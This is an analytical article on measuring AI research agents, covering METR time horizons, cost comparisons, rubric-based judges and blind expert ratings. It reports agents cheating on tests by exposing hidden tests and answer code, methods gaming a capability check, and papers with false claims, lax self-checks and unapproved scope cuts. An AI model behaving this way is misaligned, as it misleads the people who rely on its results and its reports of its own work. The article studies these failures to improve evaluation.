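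A search over 150 methods also favours methods with flaws that the other checks miss. The capability check allowed any drop in ability smaller than about 11 to 13 points. All ten of the reported methods made the model worse at following instructions, and on five of the failures the loss was between 9.5 and 12 points. Each drop was within its margin of error, but drops in all ten methods are hard to attribute to chance. The agents had found methods that traded ability for higher safety scores, with losses just small enough to pass the check.

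### Equal money

An agent that costs $4 an hour can take 37 times as long as a human who costs $150 an hour and still be cheaper. But cost per hour is useful only when considered together with what an hour produces. METR has therefore proposed comparing how much humans and agents must each spend to get the same improvement.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent achieve equal improvements for the same money. The agent is better value until spending reaches that budget, after which the person is. The costs include human labour, model fees and computing for experiments.

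METR estimated the human effort behind the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Starting in May 2024, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 documented steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. The interviews and the model's estimates both gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the contributors' time went on ideas that failed, and a fair comparison has to count those hours, just as it counts agents' failed runs.

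Six models then started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. METR found that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the estimated human rate, a 1.5% gain costs $3,750, so an agent that spent the full $10,000 to achieve it would cost more than twice as much as human work. METR estimated the expenditure horizons at between $0 and $3,300.

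The pattern resembles RE-Bench, with agents ahead on small budgets and people ahead on large ones, although these models are more than a year newer. The agents' speedrun records show that an agent found an improvement, but not what a person would have charged for it. The human figures come from two interviews and a model's estimates, and METR stresses their uncertainty. The contest had also been running for almost two years, so each further 1% improvement may now take people longer than 16 hours. If it does, the true horizons are higher than METR's estimates.

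Agents with low hourly prices can still run up large bills, because researchers run many at once. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the list prices outside customers pay. That is twice the cost of a human researcher working eight hours at $150 an hour. At the 90th percentile, daily use was $23,000. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, puts agent work at 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from 0.5.

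OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep these agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing. Comparing agents with colleagues this way requires no assumption about hourly prices, but the answers are hypothetical and come from people who have built their working day around the agents.

### Human working time as a measure of tasks

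An evaluator can avoid choosing a common budget by defining each task's length as the time people need to do it. The evaluator then looks for the length at which agents begin to fail.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, developed this approach at METR. They assembled 170 tasks, from three-second questions about which file is a script to eight-hour programming projects, and ran each agent about eight times on each. If a task was scored on a scale, they set a pass mark that represented human performance. They then fitted a curve for each agent:

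P(success) = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The human time for the task is t, and h and β are fitted to the agent's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so METR calls h the agent's 50% time horizon. A larger β means the probability of success falls more sharply as tasks get longer.

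A 12-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for 12 hours or that it reliably completes shorter tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. By that ratio, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of only two to three hours at 80%.

OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in that trend than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together.

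#### Whose time counts

Kwa and colleagues based task lengths on human timings for 148 of 169 tasks and on researchers' estimates for the other 21. The timings came from more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years of experience on average.

The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts only. On the two sets that contained the longer tasks, professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%. Those who failed would presumably have needed more time, so leaving them out probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and agents' time horizons look shorter too. The 51% success rate also means that an agent with 50% success on such tasks may be about as reliable as the professionals were.

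The choice of people matters even more. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real software problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Agents performed as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. An agent with a 10-hour horizon based on contractors' times might have a horizon of between 33 minutes and two hours based on maintainers' times. Contractors are a reasonable comparison for an agent that has never seen the code, but a company deciding whether to give a task to an agent or to its own staff needs the maintainers' time.

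Estimates of task length can also be wrong. In a separate check, Kwa and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems whose lengths annotators had estimated. Horizons on these problems doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for recent models on METR's own tasks. One likely reason is that annotators underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which would have made weaker models' horizons too short and later progress look too fast.

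The time a task takes humans doesn't closely track how difficult it is for agents. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that some spatial problems are easy for people but hard for AI, while AI can quickly do other tasks that would take people extremely long. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

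#### GPT-5.6 Sol's three horizons

METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. Estimating an agent's time horizon requires tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it passes, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest. Its estimated horizon of 12 hours has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". When only a few long tasks remain informative, how evaluators treat a handful of results can determine the estimate.

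In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task, some of its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
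|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The last estimate is at least 24 times the first, even though both come from the same runs of the same model. At one doubling every seven months, an increase that large would take more than two and a half years of progress.

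METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This makes sense for a comparison with people, since a contractor who copied the answer key would not get credit for solving the problem. But it probably underestimates the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Discarding the attempts gives an accurate estimate only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, most of the discarded attempts would have failed anyway, and the 71-hour estimate is too high. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

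METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI, it judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. It would be better to close the loopholes and run the affected tasks again. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording affect how much a model cheats, so the amount of cheating depends partly on the evaluator's choices.

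### OpenAI's own research tasks

In its November assessment, OpenAI used human time to measure the length of real tasks that its researchers had given to agents. By October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The hours are estimates of how long a person would need. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains that an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that reviews records of the work, judged whether each task had succeeded. The edition uses "the estimated time a human would take" as a stand-in for difficulty but doesn't say who or what made the estimates. The classifier probably made them too. If so, one AI system both estimated each task's length and judged its success, with no human timings to check the estimates against. Annotators'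 estimates distorted the trend on SWE-bench Verified, and something similar could happen here.

The September and November figures also define success differently. The September figures, which ran to July, included tasks where a person stepped in to help, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had at least one such intervention. The November percentages cover tasks that agents completed on their own, so the two sets don't form a single trend. In the September figures, OpenAI also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may have removed some of the hardest to judge.

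Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR's horizons. It concludes that the tasks agents can do in real research are much shorter than METR's benchmark implies, and that the difference is growing. A rough calculation supports the first conclusion. Placing the two groups of tasks at their geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and drawing METR's curve through OpenAI's two percentages gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, was 11.3 hours.

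Whether the difference is growing depends on the success rate. An increase from 50 minutes to 2.2 hours is one doubling every five months, somewhat faster than the doubling every seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025. At 80% success, the level Naam's argument concerns, the same curves give about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth. Two points can't show whether the curve fits, and the 80% figures are far outside the range of the data. Still, agents could well be getting better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.

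Some of the fivefold difference in level may come from whose time OpenAI estimated. METR's task times are mostly those of skilled people who were new to the problem. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code and the experiments, then the factor of 5 to 18 between contractors and maintainers could explain all of the difference. Any remainder could come from messier work. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, and their tasks, unlike most real ones, were all scored automatically.

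The average also combines kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's rates for August to October by broader category, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A researcher who delegated more monitoring and less serving code would see the average rise even if the agents had not improved.

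OpenAI warns that this mix may have changed as the models improved. Researchers may learn which tasks agents handle well and delegate more of them, which would raise the success rate. They may also delegate more ambitious work, which would lower it. OpenAI's September edition reports that researchers had begun to delegate longer and higher-level work. METR's suite avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but people outside OpenAI chose those tasks, and a program had to be able to score them.

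## Rubrics and the judges who apply them

Many research projects produce a paper or a body of code rather than a number that a program can check, so a judge has to decide how good the work is. The judge can be a person or a language model. Evaluators often break this decision into smaller ones by writing a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge applies one at a time. For example, it is easier to check whether the numbers in a paper's main table appear in the experiment logs than to decide whether the paper is good.

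To turn the judge's answers into a score, the evaluator then has to decide how much each criterion counts, whether a partly met criterion earns credit, and whether one failure is enough to reject the whole paper. Depending on these choices, the same answers can produce a respectable score or a zero.

### Weighted trees and plain averages

PaperBench, which Starace, Jaffe and colleagues published in 2025, is an early example of a rubric with partial credit. Agents had to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, and the researchers developed each rubric together with the paper's authors. The criteria form a tree. The replication as a whole is at the top, and it branches into parts and then into criteria small enough to judge individually. Each branch has a weight, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores:

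s_parent = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

Suppose a rubric has three branches: writing the code, running the experiments and matching the published results. An agent earns 80%, 30% and 10% on them. If the code has weight 2 and the other branches have weight 1 each, the agent scores 50%. If matching the results has weight 2 instead, the same work scores 32.5%.

The best agent scored 27% on the papers that people also attempted, 14 points below the people's 41%. The 41% is a share of weighted criteria, and a person could reach it without fully replicating any paper. These agents are now more than a year old, and the result is mostly of historical interest.

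Writing a good rubric takes expertise, and evaluators have begun to give part of the job to language models. Each research direction in *Into the Unknown* follows up on a paper by one of ten scientists. Lee and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 turn the scientists' conditions into task descriptions and rubrics in PaperBench's format. The scientists then reviewed the drafts line by line and made 112 edits, some of which changed what counted as success. For instance, one draft measured how little training data a method needed on a single group of examples, and the scientist replaced that group with several more complex ones.

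Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write the rubrics from a short set of general instructions. Each of their 310 tasks is to reproduce one figure from a well-known paper after the researchers have removed the figure. The agent has an hour and one-seventh of a graphics processor, so it often has to design a smaller version of the experiment. A judge gives five scores between 0 and 1:

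- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the replication supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether the agent acted honestly and followed its instructions

The overall score is the plain average of the five, and this choice of equal weights affects the result. Falck and colleagues had trained a small agent, Faraday, which directs OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a coding assistant. On the machine-learning papers, Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of tasks. Its advantage came from the depth of its experiments, its support for the claims and the look of its figures. It was about level with Claude on honesty and faithfulness to the paper's method, so an evaluator who cared only about those criteria would have found no clear winner between Faraday and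 Claude.

### Three gates for 15 research directions

An average lets a strong result on one criterion make up for a weak result on another. A gate does not: the work must pass it or the evaluator rejects it. Lee and colleagues used three gates:

- Integrity: the paper contains no invented results, and its claims agree with the code and logs.
- Completeness: the agent has delivered the required paper, code and records.
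- Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

One of the 15 directions came from a materials scientist. An existing method predicts the energies of atoms and the forces between them from a hand-designed description of each atom's surroundings, and the scientist wanted a model to learn the description instead. The new method had to be at least as accurate as the old one on tantalum, and agents had to try it on at least one other metal. Its gain in data efficiency counted as substantial only if it matched the old method's full accuracy with at most half the training data.

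The agents knew all of these conditions in advance, so hidden requirements did not cause their failures. They also had the original paper, its code and data, and internet access. For six of the directions, they had eight large graphics processors.

Under strict grading, which requires meeting every criterion, 21 of the 135 papers passed for integrity, one for completeness and none for sufficiency. The results are quite different under "almost" grading, which requires meeting 90% of the criteria. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers passed.

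| Agent | Integrity: strict / almost | Completeness: strict / almost | Sufficiency: strict / almost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 / 13 | 1 / 8 | 0 / 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 / 9 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 / 9 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Each of the other four | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

GPT-6 Astra completed one paper under the strict rule and eight (53%) under the easier one. Even under the easier rule, at most four of its papers could have passed all three gates, because only four passed the last gate.

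The most common problem, found in 128 papers, was missing or inadequate files or records. The required items included a plan timestamped before the evaluation and separate training logs for each random seed. Another 83 papers missed the scientific targets. The remaining 52 failed for other reasons, such as departures from the required method or weak analysis.

The sufficiency gate also makes no allowance for an idea that doesn't work. Nobody had pursued these directions before, so some of the targets may not be achievable. In one attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol's method beat the baseline on part of the data but did worse when fitted to all of it, and worse on all three additional materials. The agent tried at length to improve the method, then reported the shortfall in its paper. A human scientist might have done the same and would also have failed the gate.

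Lee and colleagues interpret such cases as giving up too early. They read the records of 64 attempts and found that in 34 the agent recognised an unmet requirement but settled for a weaker solution or only documented the problem. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission. The most common fault, found in 58 attempts, was that the agent checked its own work leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned some experiments at two settings but scheduled four of them at only one. It then built its completion check from the faulty schedule, and the check showed all 41 runs as finished. More time would not necessarily have helped, because an agent's longer attempts met no more of the criteria than its shorter ones.

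### Passing 98% of the criteria

Suppose a paper has to meet n criteria and has the same independent chance p of meeting each. Its chance of passing a strict gate is

P(strict) = p^n

A paper with an independent 98% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria has a 0.98^20 = 0.67 chance of meeting them all, so about a third of such papers fail if every criterion is required. Under "almost" grading, a paper can miss two of the 20, so nearly all pass.

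| Chance of meeting each criterion | Pass all 20 | Pass at least 18 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 99% |
| 95% | 36% | 92% |
| 90% | 12% | 68% |
| 84% | 3% | 36% |

GPT-6 Astra met 97.8% of the integrity criteria and 83.6% of the criteria for completeness and sufficiency. These rates are close to the top and bottom rows, so 11 honest papers out of 15 and almost no complete ones is roughly the expected result. The comparison is loose because the number of criteria differs between directions and one mistake can violate several at once.

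The strict score of zero hides large differences between agents. GLM-5.3, one of the three open-weight agents, met only 44% of the completeness and sufficiency criteria but had the same strict score as GPT-6 Astra. If agents improve steadily, the strict score could stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. With 20 independent criteria, raising the chance of meeting each one from 84% to 90% adds 9 percentage points to the strict pass rate, while raising it from 90% to 98% adds 55.

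Human work can also fail when a rubric requires every criterion to be met. In the benchmark by You and colleagues, the physicists' own papers averaged 96.2%. If a paper had a 96.2% chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria, it would meet all 20 less than half the time.

Which rule is better depends on the criterion. One false claim about an experiment can make a paper worthless, but a missing log file usually doesn't, so it makes sense to be strict about integrity and more forgiving about completeness. A gate can also cover only the essential criteria, as in the physics benchmark.

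### False claims and misplaced numbers

Lee and colleagues describe the 114 papers that failed the integrity gate as "not honest". Of these, 90 did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. A paper could have several of these faults. Only two presented hard-coded results as if the agent had computed them.

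In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files, but the papers had attached them to the wrong experiment, metric or run. For example, an agent might report an accuracy that it had measured for a different model.

A reader can't rely on a misattributed number any more than on an invented one, but the distinction matters for the design of the rubric. A judge who only checks that a number appears somewhere in the files would accept 87% to 95% of the misattributed ones. To catch these, the judge has to find out which run produced the number, which is much more work in a directory with thousands of results.

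Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that does this without a language model, by comparing the text around a number with the possible sources. When it certified a number, human annotators agreed in 78 of 85 cases. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims, and most of the rest were also traceable. An evaluator could use it to reduce the number of claims a person has to check, but should not treat a claim as false because the program did not certify it.

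### GPT-6 Astra grading itself and its rivals

GPT-6 Astra, the judge in *Into the Unknown*, graded every paper four times, and a criterion counted as met if the judge marked it as met in at least three of the four gradings. Grading all 135 papers took 63 hours, or about 28 minutes each, while producing a paper took more than 14 hours. It would be hard to get scientists to check so many papers and code directories at that speed.

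The judge was an OpenAI model, and papers by OpenAI's agents did best. OpenAI's two agents passed the strict integrity gate with 17 of 30 papers, Anthropic's four agents with 4 of 60, and the three open-weight agents with none of 45. OpenAI's agents may be more careful, but a judge that favours its own developer's models could produce the same pattern. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research by Panickssery and colleagues (2024) that found language models can recognise and prefer their own text, and also note that the order in which a model sees the candidates can change its verdict.

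To test the judge, Lee and colleagues gave scientists three agent-written follow-ups to their own papers, without revealing which agent had written which. They split the scientists' comments into individual criticisms and checked whether the rubric covered each one. If it did, they checked whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the same verdict.

| Subject of the criticism | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Covered, and the judge agreed |
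|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to meet the research direction | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 94% | 78% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 48% |

The first row supports using the judge to score what the rubrics were written to measure. Agreement was lower on broader questions of quality, for which the scientists had not written criteria. One scientist complained that an agent's paper summarised earlier methods without explaining how they had motivated the new one. GPT-6 Astra gave the paper full marks for engaging with the literature, based on its comparisons with those methods.

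This test starts from criticisms, so it can reveal faults that the judge misses, but not faults that it finds where a scientist would see none. A judge that failed every paper on every criterion would agree with all the criticisms that the rubric covered. The test also can't show whether the judge, GPT-6 Astra, grades its own papers too generously, because the three papers came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

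#### Repeating the grading

A judge should also reach the same verdict when it grades the same paper again. Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade 52 papers four times. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the papers the same overall grade all four times, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual criteria, but its rare changes more often affected a criterion that decided whether the paper passed.

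Under a strict gate, small judging errors can fail many papers that deserve to pass. Suppose a paper deserves to pass all 20 criteria, but the judge wrongly fails each one 5% of the time. The paper then has a 0.95^20, or 36%, chance of passing a single grading. If the judge grades it four times and each criterion needs three passing votes, the chance rises to 75%, provided that the errors are independent. Voting helps much less if the judge repeats the same mistakes, and Lee and colleagues point out that a judge can be consistent and still be wrong.

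#### A judge from another company

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from a different company regrade 30 of the papers for integrity, using the official instructions and rubric. It ranked the groups of agents from different developers in the same order as GPT-6 Astra had, which is evidence against a bias strong enough to determine the ranking. However, the second judge passed twice as many papers, so the number that count as honest depends heavily on the judge.

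The same order does not rule out a smaller bias. Write P_J for the pass rate under the original judge J and P_K for the rate under the second judge K. The difference between the judges' treatment of J's own family of models and the rest is

B = [P_J(own) − P_J(others)] − [P_K(own) − P_K(others)]

As an invented example, suppose J passes 40% of its own family's papers and 10% of the others, while K passes 55% and 45% of the same two groups. If the groups are equal in size, K passes twice as many papers overall and ranks the groups in the same order. But the gap between the groups is 30 points under J and only 10 under K, so B is 20 points. A sample of 30 papers is too small to estimate B well, and even a large B would not show which judge was biased. To find that out, the scientists would have to grade GPT-6 Astra's papers blind alongside the others.

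### What blind experts preferred

GPT-5.5 had a similar conflict of interest in the figure-replication study, where it judged all the agents' work, including its own. It could inspect the files, rerun the code and see the original figure. Its scores put Claude Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5, so any bias toward its own work was not strong enough to put it first.

Faraday's lead is harder to trust, because Falck and colleagues had trained it to get high scores from the same kind of judge. Although Faraday never saw the rubrics and also did well on papers from fields outside its training, it could have learned what earns a high score from GPT-5.5 as well as how to replicate a result. Falck and colleagues therefore paid 20 people who had PhDs or were working towards them to rank the agents' attempts without knowing which agent had made each one.

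The first of their two studies tested the judge. In 76 rankings, 19 experts each time ordered six attempts at one task from best to worst. Falck and colleagues compared the rankings with those of the rubric judge and of a simpler judge, the same model with general instructions like the ones the experts received. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0 is what random rankings would give on average, and 1 means complete agreement. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

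| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge, two separate gradings | 0.66 | 83% |
| Simpler judge, two separate gradings | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and an expert | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simpler judge and an expert | 0.15 | 58% |

The rubric clearly made the judge more consistent, but it is much less certain that it brought the judge closer to the experts. On pairs where the two judges disagreed, the experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which is not a statistically significant majority (p = 0.109). Falck and colleagues' claim that the judge "reliably captures human taste" is stronger than their results support.

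However, the choice of tasks probably made agreement lower than usual. Falck and colleagues started with 131 tasks that an expert could reasonably assess. They kept those where both judges saw the largest differences in quality between attempts, then chose the ten, each from a different paper, on which the judges disagreed most. This is a sensible way to find out which judge is better, because tasks on which they agree can't show that. But disputed tasks are likely to be difficult for experts too, so the 60% is not an estimate for a typical task.

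The second study tested Faraday. Eleven experts produced 41 rankings, each comparing one attempt by Faraday, one by Claude Opus 4.8 and one by GPT-5.5. They ranked Faraday above Claude in 80% of the rankings, above GPT-5.5 in 88%, and above both in 71%. By chance, it would rank above both a third of the time.

The selection favoured Faraday, because experts saw only attempts for which the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than both rivals, on a scale from 0 to 1. The results therefore show that experts usually agree with the judge when its scores differ widely, though even then they preferred Claude in one ranking out of five. As Falck and colleagues acknowledge, the results can't show whether experts prefer Faraday on average. A random sample of tasks would have answered that more useful question, and 41 rankings might have been enough for a rough estimate.

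### Agents' papers and human preprints

Neither of these rubric-based studies included human attempts at the same tasks. An experiment on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing scientific papers, compared agents' papers with human ones. From August to November 2026, nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 papers there. People chose the general directions and budgets, and agents formed the hypotheses, ran the computational experiments and reviewed one another's work. The organisers published their results on 19 November without peer review, according to Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026).

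Two AI judges then graded 202 of the agents' papers and comparable recent preprints written by people, without knowing which were which. The Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* gives the average scores out of 10.

| Criterion | Agents | Humans | Measured advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 | +2.02 |
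| Support for the conclusions | 9.32 | 7.23 | +2.09 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 | −0.40 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 | −0.30 |

Who wins overall depends on the weights. Let w be the combined weight of rigour and support, split equally between them, and let novelty and significance share the rest equally. The agents' overall advantage is then

A(w) = 2.055w − 0.35(1 − w) = 2.405w − 0.35

| Weight on rigour and support | Weight on novelty and significance | Agents | Humans | A |
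|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 8.11 | 7.26 | +0.85 |
| 25% | 75% | 7.58 | 7.33 | +0.25 |
| 10% | 90% | 7.26 | 7.37 | −0.11 |

The agents lead overall unless novelty and significance together get more than about 85% of the weight. Few evaluators would deliberately weight them that heavily, so the agents' lead seems safe at first.

But the calculation assumes that a point means the same on every criterion. Judges may use most of the scale for rigour and give nearly every paper about a 7 for novelty. If, to take invented figures, papers' scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points for rigour and support but only 0.25 points for novelty and significance, the agents' average lead on rigour and support would be 1.37 standard deviations, and the humans' average lead on novelty and significance would be 1.40. The two sides would be practically tied if these standardised scores were weighted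 equally. Without the real standard deviations, nobody can tell how large a 0.4-point lead in novelty is relative to the usual spread of scores.

Scoring each side by its lowest average on any criterion would also remove most of the agents' lead. Agents would get 7.04, their average for significance, and humans would get 7.00, their average for rigour. This rule suits a journal that wants every paper to be both sound and interesting, though the journal would have to apply it to individual papers rather than to averages.

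The scores also depend on whether AI judges can compare human and AI writing fairly. If they give higher scores to text that resembles their own, the agents' lead in rigour is overstated. The same bias would probably have raised the agents' novelty scores, yet people still scored higher on novelty. The human lead in novelty is therefore somewhat more credible than its size suggests. It also fits the organisers' observation that agents often chose familiar topics and made small changes to existing tests.

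Rigour is hard to judge from a paper's text alone. Some agents that reviewed papers during the experiment reran the code and found errors not visible in the manuscript. Báo Mới reports that when someone checked important review comments against the code and data, the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases. A judge who only read the papers could have missed errors like these, and would then probably have given the papers high scores for rigour.

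## Grading ideas and grading finished projects

Judges can examine the code and data behind a finished paper, but for a research idea they have only a description of work that nobody has done yet. They often grade ideas anyway, because a researcher can write one up in an afternoon but may need months to carry it out.

Research involves choosing a problem, proposing an approach, running experiments, interpreting the results and writing them up. A comparison of people and agents may grade only one of these stages, and any measured advantage then applies only to that stage. If experts prefer agents' ideas, agents' projects will turn out better only to the extent that experts can tell from a proposal what will work. Two linked studies tested this ability by having experts grade the same ideas before and after researchers carried them out.

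### Blind ratings of proposals

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural-language processing, the field that develops software for human language. Most were PhD students, and the 49 had written an average of 12 papers each. Each had ten days to write one proposal and spent about five and a half hours on it. The pay was $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best proposals. The proposals covered seven topics: bias, coding, safety, multilingual models, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty. They all had to be about prompting (improving a model's answers by changing its instructions) so that other researchers could later test them with little computing.

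The AI proposals came from an agent running on the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, the agent retrieved related papers and generated 4,000 short ideas. Removing near-duplicates left about 200. The agent then ranked the remaining proposals in a tournament, with the same model choosing the better of two proposals in each match. The highest-ranked proposals entered the study. In a separate condition, one of the researchers chose the AI proposals by hand.

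Each human proposal had an AI counterpart on the same topic, and all followed one template, from problem statement to fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and a researcher checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts trying to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. Length may still have been a cue, since the human proposals averaged 902 words and the AI proposals 1,186.

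Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, scoring each proposal from 1 to 10. The table averages the reviews for each idea first, so every condition has 49 scores.

| Criterion | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas chosen by hand | A, AI minus human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 | +0.76 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 | +0.62 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 | −0.23 |
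| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 | +0.38 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 | +0.14 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty is 0.57 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normal, a randomly chosen AI idea would score higher on novelty than a randomly chosen human idea about two times in three. The lead was statistically significant in every analysis Si and colleagues ran on the reviews. The AI ideas scored lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

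The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of ideas they had worked on before. The agent submitted the ideas it ranked highest out of about 200. That selection probably helped it less than one might expect, because its rankings hardly matched the experts' ratings. When Si and colleagues used the ranking method to separate the best-rated quarter of proposals from the worst-rated quarter, it was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

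The experts hardly agreed with one another either. On the same kind of test, one half of the reviewers matched the other half 56.1% of the time, compared with 71.9% for reviewers of papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference. Their overall scores correlated with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but almost not at all with feasibility (0.10), so a reviewer might rate an idea highly despite doubting that it could be carried out. Reviewers did notice practical faults in the AI proposals, including vague methods, unsuitable datasets and assumptions that were unlikely to hold.

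### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

In the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to turn ideas from the first study into finished projects. Each researcher named preferred topics and then received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether a person or the agent had proposed it. Nineteen worked on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and delivered code and a short paper. They could change experimental details such as the dataset, but not the core method. Another 58 researchers wrote 181 blind reviews of the projects.

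| Criterion | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | A before | A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 | +0.87 | −0.17 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 | +1.25 | −0.59 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 | +1.17 | −0.66 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 | +0.79 | −0.56 |

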